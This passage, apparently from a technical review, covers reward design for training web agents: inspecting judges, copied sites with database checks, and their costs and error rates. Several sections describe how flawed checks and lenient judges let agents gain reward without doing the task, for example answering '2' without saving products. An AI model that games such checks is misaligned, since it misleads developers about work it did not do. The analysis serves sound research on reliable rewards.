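During training, if five runs of the same task share one shop account, an order from the first could make the next four look successful. The judge would need order times or numbers to tell the orders apart, or the developer would need to give each run its own account. Real purchases would also cost money and might need cancelling, so inspection on live sites is currently most practical for public information and for accounts created for testing.

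### Cost per verdict

Inspection costs more than reading screenshots, but the difference depends heavily on the design.

| System | Judge that reads the recording | Judge that inspects |
|---|---|---|
| ProRe | $0.010–0.017 | $0.063 |
| Interactive Reward Agent with GPT-5.5 | 3,050 tokens | 14,900 tokens (median), 59,500 (mean) |
| Interactive Reward Agent with Qwen3.6 | 2,980 tokens | 25,900 tokens (median), about 139,000 (mean) |
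| VAGEN, compared with ZeroGUI | 14.1 images, 832 output tokens | 11.9 images, 1,218 output tokens |

The means for the Interactive Reward Agent are far above the medians because a few inspections run very long. VAGEN needs fewer images than the screenshot judge because it chooses which ones to open. But it takes about 17 steps per verdict on the Claude agent's runs, and the figures leave out the text it reads and the time it occupies a machine.

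At ProRe's price, the 43,200 verdicts in a typical OpenWebRL training run would cost about $2,700, compared with $545 for GPT-4.1 reading the record. Dai and colleagues argue that better verdicts can make up for the extra cost because the developer wastes fewer successful runs. They estimate that collecting 1,000 correctly recognised successes would cost $1,749 with ProRe and $1,767 with the best screenshot judge, a saving of only 1%. The estimate does not include the cost of harm from false successes.

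Developers can reduce the cost by inspecting only the runs that a cheaper judge accepts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, and the cheaper judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. It accepts 34 runs, 18 of them successes, so its precision is 53%. If the inspecting judge then accepts 90% of those successes and 10% of those failures, precision rises to 91%, and only 34 runs have to be inspected. The gain would be smaller if both judges tended to accept the same failures.

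VAGEN's judge instead inspects the site or app only when it can't reach a confident verdict from the recording. This saves work on both obvious successes and obvious failures, but if a failed run shows a convincing confirmation page, the judge can reward it without checking the order history.

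## Copied and synthetic websites with programmatic checks

A developer who runs the whole website controls its pages, its database and the starting data, so completing a task produces a known change in the database. A few lines of code can check for that change and decide the reward, although the code can also be wrong. The developer therefore doesn't need a model to read screenshots or search the site after a run.

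### The kettle order as a database condition

Suppose the kettle shop is a copy on the developer's own server. Software resets its database before each run, and afterwards a check compares the orders with the starting data. The run succeeds if this condition holds:

```
exactly one new order exists, and in that order:
  customer       = test_user
  status         = "placed"
  items          = one kettle, quantity 1
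  colour         = "blue"
  capacity_ml    = 1700
  price_paid     < 40.00
  delivery_date <= friday
```

All four failed kettle runs fail this check, whatever the agent writes. The run that stops at the cart and the out-of-stock run create no order. The other two fail because the small kettle has a capacity of 1500 and the misread price appears as 43.99. Checks like this are also fast. *WebHarbor* reports an average of about four seconds for a check and seven for a reset.

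The check covers only the fields it lists. An agent that orders the right kettle but also changes the customer's saved address could still pass, unless the check requires the rest of the database to stay the same. The agent could also pass after giving the user the wrong delivery date, unless a separate test covers its reply.

### Rebuilding real sites

Coding agents have made it much cheaper to copy a website. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave screenshots of real sites to a coding agent built on GPT-5.2 and had it write working versions, each with a database and a programming interface for reading the data. The agent then used each copy in a browser and fixed the bugs it found. Each site took 84 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. The project reports 149 sites with 7,400 tasks. In a separate count of 136 candidate sites, 97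 supplied the training data and 39 failed, often because the agent left out a script to start the server.

A model writes each task together with a short program that finds the answer through the programming interface. On a copy of Apartments.com, one task is to find the name and price of the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program sorts the listings by price and returns the first one. The result confirms that the data contains an answer and supplies the text that the agent's reply must include. Much of the data is invented (one copied recipe site lists a gluten-free cinnamon crumb cake as Korean), so an agent can't rely on knowledge of the real site.

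For *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead began with recordings of people using the kinds of site the team wanted to copy. A coding agent turned the recordings into a specification and built the site. The first version typically had buttons that did nothing, and people reviewed the site over three to five rounds. The team made only six sites, including an email service and a calendar, but filled them with detailed, consistent data.

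When a task changes data on one of these sites, software lists every database row that differs before and after the run. A language model then decides whether the list contains all the changes the task required and no others. The verdict still comes from a model, but it is based on the actual changes instead of the agent's account of them. Awadallah and colleagues consider these verdicts more reliable than those of the Universal Verifier, the rubric-based judge described earlier, but don't publish error rates for them.

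*WebHarbor* relied more on people. Its 57 contributors spent about five months on 153 sites with 3,518 tasks, and built only the pages and data that the tasks needed. Reviewers wrote the checks and went through each site two or three times, for one to two hours each. In a pilot of 26 sites, 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as unresponsive buttons. Coding agents often miss these problems.

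### Testing and repairing generated sites

Sites that a model generates from a short description often contain tasks that nobody could complete. For *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 sites in six areas, including banking and health care. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible, and the average site had 12.4 defects. Some links led nowhere, some products had different prices on different pages, and some forms had no working submit button.

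The software tests links and database fields with fixed rules, and uses four GPT-4 checkers for problems that require understanding the content. It repairs defects in order of dependency, fixing a faulty database field before the pages that depend on it. It stops when it finds no critical defects and can find a sequence of actions that completes each task. This process raised the share of tasks that could be completed to 94.8% and took about 18 minutes per site.

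The 94.8% comes from much the same test that the software uses to decide when to stop, so the results from human testers are more independent evidence. They completed 36.9% of the tasks on the original sites and 91.4% after the repairs.

*AutoWebWorld* (2026) tries to avoid such defects by defining a site's possible states and the actions that connect them before a coding agent writes any pages. An agent succeeds if it reaches a specified goal state. The project produced 11,663 verified runs on 29 sites, at $0.04 per run.

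### Checks for desktop software

Developers can also write checks for existing programs. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides them for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with about seven checks per task. The code reads saved files, settings and the programs' databases. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in adjacent cells but typed both words into one cell. The result looks almost right in a screenshot, but code that reads the cells can detect the mistake.

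People judged 120 of the runs. The code agreed with them on 113, and a model judge that could choose which screenshots to inspect agreed on 95.

The checking code was less accurate before it was repaired. Wei and colleagues had a strong agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared the code's verdicts with a model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the code was wrong on 76 of those. In one case, an agent correctly tagged three photos in the photo editor darktable, but the code checked the wrong database file for the tags and marked four of the ten criteria as failed. Automatic repair fixed 68 of the 76 errors, and the code's agreement with human judgments rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

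This method finds an error only if the code and the model disagree, so it misses failed runs that both accept. Code also can't easily test everything a user might want. For instance, it may be unable to detect whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes. Wei and colleagues removed 17 tasks from the benchmark for reasons like this. They did not use the checks to train an agent.

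### Reproducible sites that still use a judge

A copied site can behave the same way in every run and still need a model to decide the reward. Kar and colleagues used two kinds of reproducible site in Weblica. In the first, software records a real site's responses and replays them. In the second, a coding agent writes pages that run entirely in the browser and store data such as cart contents there. Neither kind has a server database that records a completed order.

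Weblica rewards runs with a GPT-4o judge, which agreed with people 88% of the time. That figure doesn't show what share of failed runs the judge accepted. If 40% of the runs succeeded and every disagreement was a failed run that the judge accepted, it would have accepted 20% of the failed runs. If only half the disagreements were of this kind, it would have accepted 10%.

The judge can also return a third verdict, "website failure", for a run that was going well until a technical problem or a CAPTCHA stopped it. The system discards these runs, so the agent is neither penalised for the block nor rewarded for reporting it honestly.

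*MintAct* (2026) also uses a language-model judge, for about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 generated mobile and desktop environments. Using a judge avoids the work of writing a correct check for each task, which is otherwise necessary even on sites with databases.

*WebHarbor* has databases and scripted checks, but it used GPT-4.1 as the judge during training to compare its agent with the one from OpenWebRL, the live-website system described earlier. Both agents started from the same imitation-trained model. The scripts and a separate model judge then scored that model and both agents on *WebHarbor*'s test tasks.

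| Agent | Success rate by scripts | Success rate by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 35.5% |
| After training on live sites | 19.7% | 25.7% |
| After training on copied sites | 30.0% | 41.5% |

Training on copied sites raised the agent's score by 6.0 points according to the judge, but only 0.9 according to the scripts. The scripts and judge disagreed on 13% of this agent's runs, and the scores imply that the judge was more lenient in nearly all of these cases. The agent may have learned to fail in ways a judge accepts, even though the test judge was not the one used in training. It may also have learned valid solutions that the scripts reject. Human labels on the disputed runs could distinguish these explanations.

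The agent trained on live sites doesn't show the same pattern. Its two scores are about six points apart, much like those of the agent before reinforcement learning. The test probably understates disagreement in general, because *WebHarbor* kept only tasks on which the scripts and a judge had usually agreed.

### When the check is wrong

A check can reject a good result that its author didn't anticipate. The kettle condition would reject a kettle listed as "navy", although many users would accept it. Whoever writes the check must also decide whether the $40 limit includes delivery, which the user may not have specified. Older rule-based checks often rejected successful runs for such reasons, and *WebHarbor* acknowledges that its scripts may miss valid alternatives. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the browser directly, the scripts accepted 86.7% of its runs and the judge accepted 95.4%. Some of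 that gap may come from good solutions that the scripts rejected.

A check can also accept a task that the agent never did. On a copy of Best Buy's site, one task by Chae and colleagues asks the agent to sign in, save two particular products and report how many items it has saved. The published check tests only whether the answer is "2", so an agent could pass by working out the number from the request, without saving anything. Another task asks how severe a drug interaction is and what advice the site gives, but the published check tests only for the word "minor".

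In both cases, the check tests only what the agent wrote, not everything it was asked to do. Comparing the database before and after the run would show that the saved products were missing. The check would have to look for the advice in the answer to catch that it was missing too.

Even a correct final state may not prove that the agent learned the intended skill. *WebHarbor* warns that copied sites can contain unintended shortcuts or reveal answers through the interface. Its sites include similar but unsuitable items so that an agent can't succeed by choosing the only product on the page.

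Errors are harder to find when the same model writes the task and its check. Suppose the model interprets "a 1.7-litre kettle" as "at least 1.7 litres". Its checking program may then accept a two-litre kettle. Running the program won't reveal the mistake, because it will still run without errors and return an answer.

Chae and colleagues had four graduate students review a sample of 30 sites and tasks, with two students on each. The students considered 90% of the tasks possible but only 76% of the checks correct. With so few examples, the true share of correct checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The most common cause of incorrect checks was that resetting a site filled its database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Running the program again fixes this problem, but not a misunderstanding of the task.

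A wrong check gives the same wrong reward every time. This may do limited harm if each task has a different error, as in the coding experiment with leaky tests described earlier. The saved-items check is more worrying because checks like it could teach an agent a general habit of giving the expected answer without doing the work.

### Impossible tasks and partial credit

An impossible task with an accurate check always gives a reward of 0. Under GRPO, the agent learns nothing from it, but other training methods can do more harm. Zhang and colleagues used PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward to expect in each situation, and penalized the agent slightly for every step. Sensible actions on an impossible task can therefore seem worse than they are.

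They tested this by putting individual defects back into repaired sites and training a separate agent for each one. Missing submit buttons, inaccessible forms and impossible success conditions reduced success the most. Invalid text and prices were more common but usually less harmful. In another test, leaving out the checker for impossible tasks lowered the trained agent's success rate on new synthetic sites from 58.7% to 38.5%.

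Database conditions can also reward partial progress. Zhang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for completing a task and up to 0.5 for meeting intermediate conditions. If the kettle task had five equally weighted conditions, a run that met four and stopped would earn 0.4, and a complete run would earn 1.5, before the penalty for each step. These partial rewards raised success on new synthetic sites from 42.6% to 58.7%. They also matched final success better than a language model's progress scores, which were high for many failed runs.

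Wei and colleagues define a run's reward as the share of its checks that pass. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of their tasks and had an average reward of 88.4%, so its failed runs earned about 63% on average. A developer who used that score in training would give large rewards to many failed runs, even if every check was correct.

### Results on other benchmarks and live sites

Training on copied and synthetic sites has improved results elsewhere, though the comparisons differ in what they hold constant.

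| Training | Test | Comparison agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| Chae and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Awadallah and colleagues, copies of four sites | The same four sites, live | 73.4% | 83.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, repaired sites | Part of WebArena | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, repaired sites | WebShop | 29.6% | 43.8% |
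| Kar and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| *WebHarbor*, 4 billion parameters | WebVoyager | 60.2% | 81.2% |

Zhang and colleagues used an agent trained on unrepaired sites for comparison. WebShop is a simulated shop, so their results don't show how well the agent would do on live websites.

Awadallah and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training on copied websites transfers to the originals. They copied Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, trained an agent on runs from the copies, and tested it on the live sites. Its success rate was higher than a comparison agent's on all four. But the comparison agent had trained on only a small amount of data from unrelated sites, so the ten-point gain also includes the effect of more data. The experiment shows that agents can learn skills on copies that work on the real sites, but not whether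 they learn them as well as they would on the real sites.

Chae and colleagues also compared their method with PAE, which uses a model judge, on copies of WebArena sites. Their agents improved more than PAE's, but the two methods also used different tasks and websites, so the comparison doesn't show how much replacing the judge with code helped.

*WebHarbor* comes closer to isolating the effect of the sites, because it used the same judge, starting model and training method as OpenWebRL. On the live benchmarks, its agent scored 81.2% on WebVoyager and 70.4% on Online-Mind2Web, while OpenWebRL's scored 74.1% and 67.0%. However, *WebHarbor* took the OpenWebRL scores from that system's own paper and excluded runs that CAPTCHAs or similar problems made invalid. In a later analysis, only 139 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks were valid for all three agents, so the 3.4-point lead there is weak evidence.

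WebArena avoids these problems because it runs offline and has programmatic checks. On 226 of its tasks, the success rate was 26.1% before reinforcement learning, 28.8% after training on copied sites and 20.4% after training on live sites. The live-trained agent scored lower here than before training, although its scores from model judges on live benchmarks had risen substantially.

One possible reason is that live training tasks rarely involve logging in or changing data, so the agent gets little practice at either. A lenient judge could also have taught it bad habits, but that alone can't explain the result, because GPT-4.1 also judged the runs on copied sites and the agent trained there did not get worse.

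### Mixing copied sites with live ones

Copied sites leave out some of what makes the web difficult. Awadallah and colleagues report that the differences between their copies and the real sites include advertisements, delays, changing content and different layouts. *WebHarbor* replaces some interactive maps and real-time displays with static versions. Kar and colleagues add pop-ups and advertising banners to some synthetic sites. An agent that trains only on copies may still get little practice with login walls, CAPTCHAs or pages that change overnight.

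An untrained agent can't safely place orders or send messages on live sites. When Awadallah and colleagues collect runs on such sites, a model stops the run if the agent asks its simulated user about creating an account or completing a checkout. On a synthetic site, the agent can practise completing these actions, and the developer can reset the database afterwards.

The main reason to combine live and synthetic sites is that live sites provide variety and realistic obstacles, while synthetic sites provide safe practice with accounts and purchases, along with more reliable rewards. In the training data for Fara1.5, 60.0% of the examples come from live sites and 12.8% from synthetic ones. Most of the rest teach the model to fill in forms, interact with users and recognize items on the screen.

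The resulting 9-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 71.8% of new tasks on the six synthetic sites, compared with 18.8% for the earlier Fara-7B, which had trained only on the open web. On Online-Mind2Web, the new agent scored 63.4% and Fara-7B scored 34.1%. These gains can't be credited to the mixture alone, because the new agent also started from a stronger model and learned from better runs. Awadallah and colleagues tried different proportions before choosing the final mixture, but didn't publish a comparison with live or synthetic data alone.

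Kar and colleagues compared training on synthetic and recorded sites. Agents scored 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web after training on synthetic sites alone and 35.3% after training on recorded sites alone. The researchers' first attempts at mixing the two brought no further improvement. But the recorded sites were offline copies, and the same model judged the runs on both kinds, so the result is weak evidence about combining database checks with judged runs on live sites.

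A mixture of live and synthetic sites also keeps some of the judge's errors. Awadallah and colleagues count a live run as correct if it earns at least 80% of the Universal Verifier's process points. A run that buys the 1.5-litre kettle on a live site could just reach that threshold, and the agent in training could learn to copy it. A correct database check on a synthetic site would reject the same purchase.
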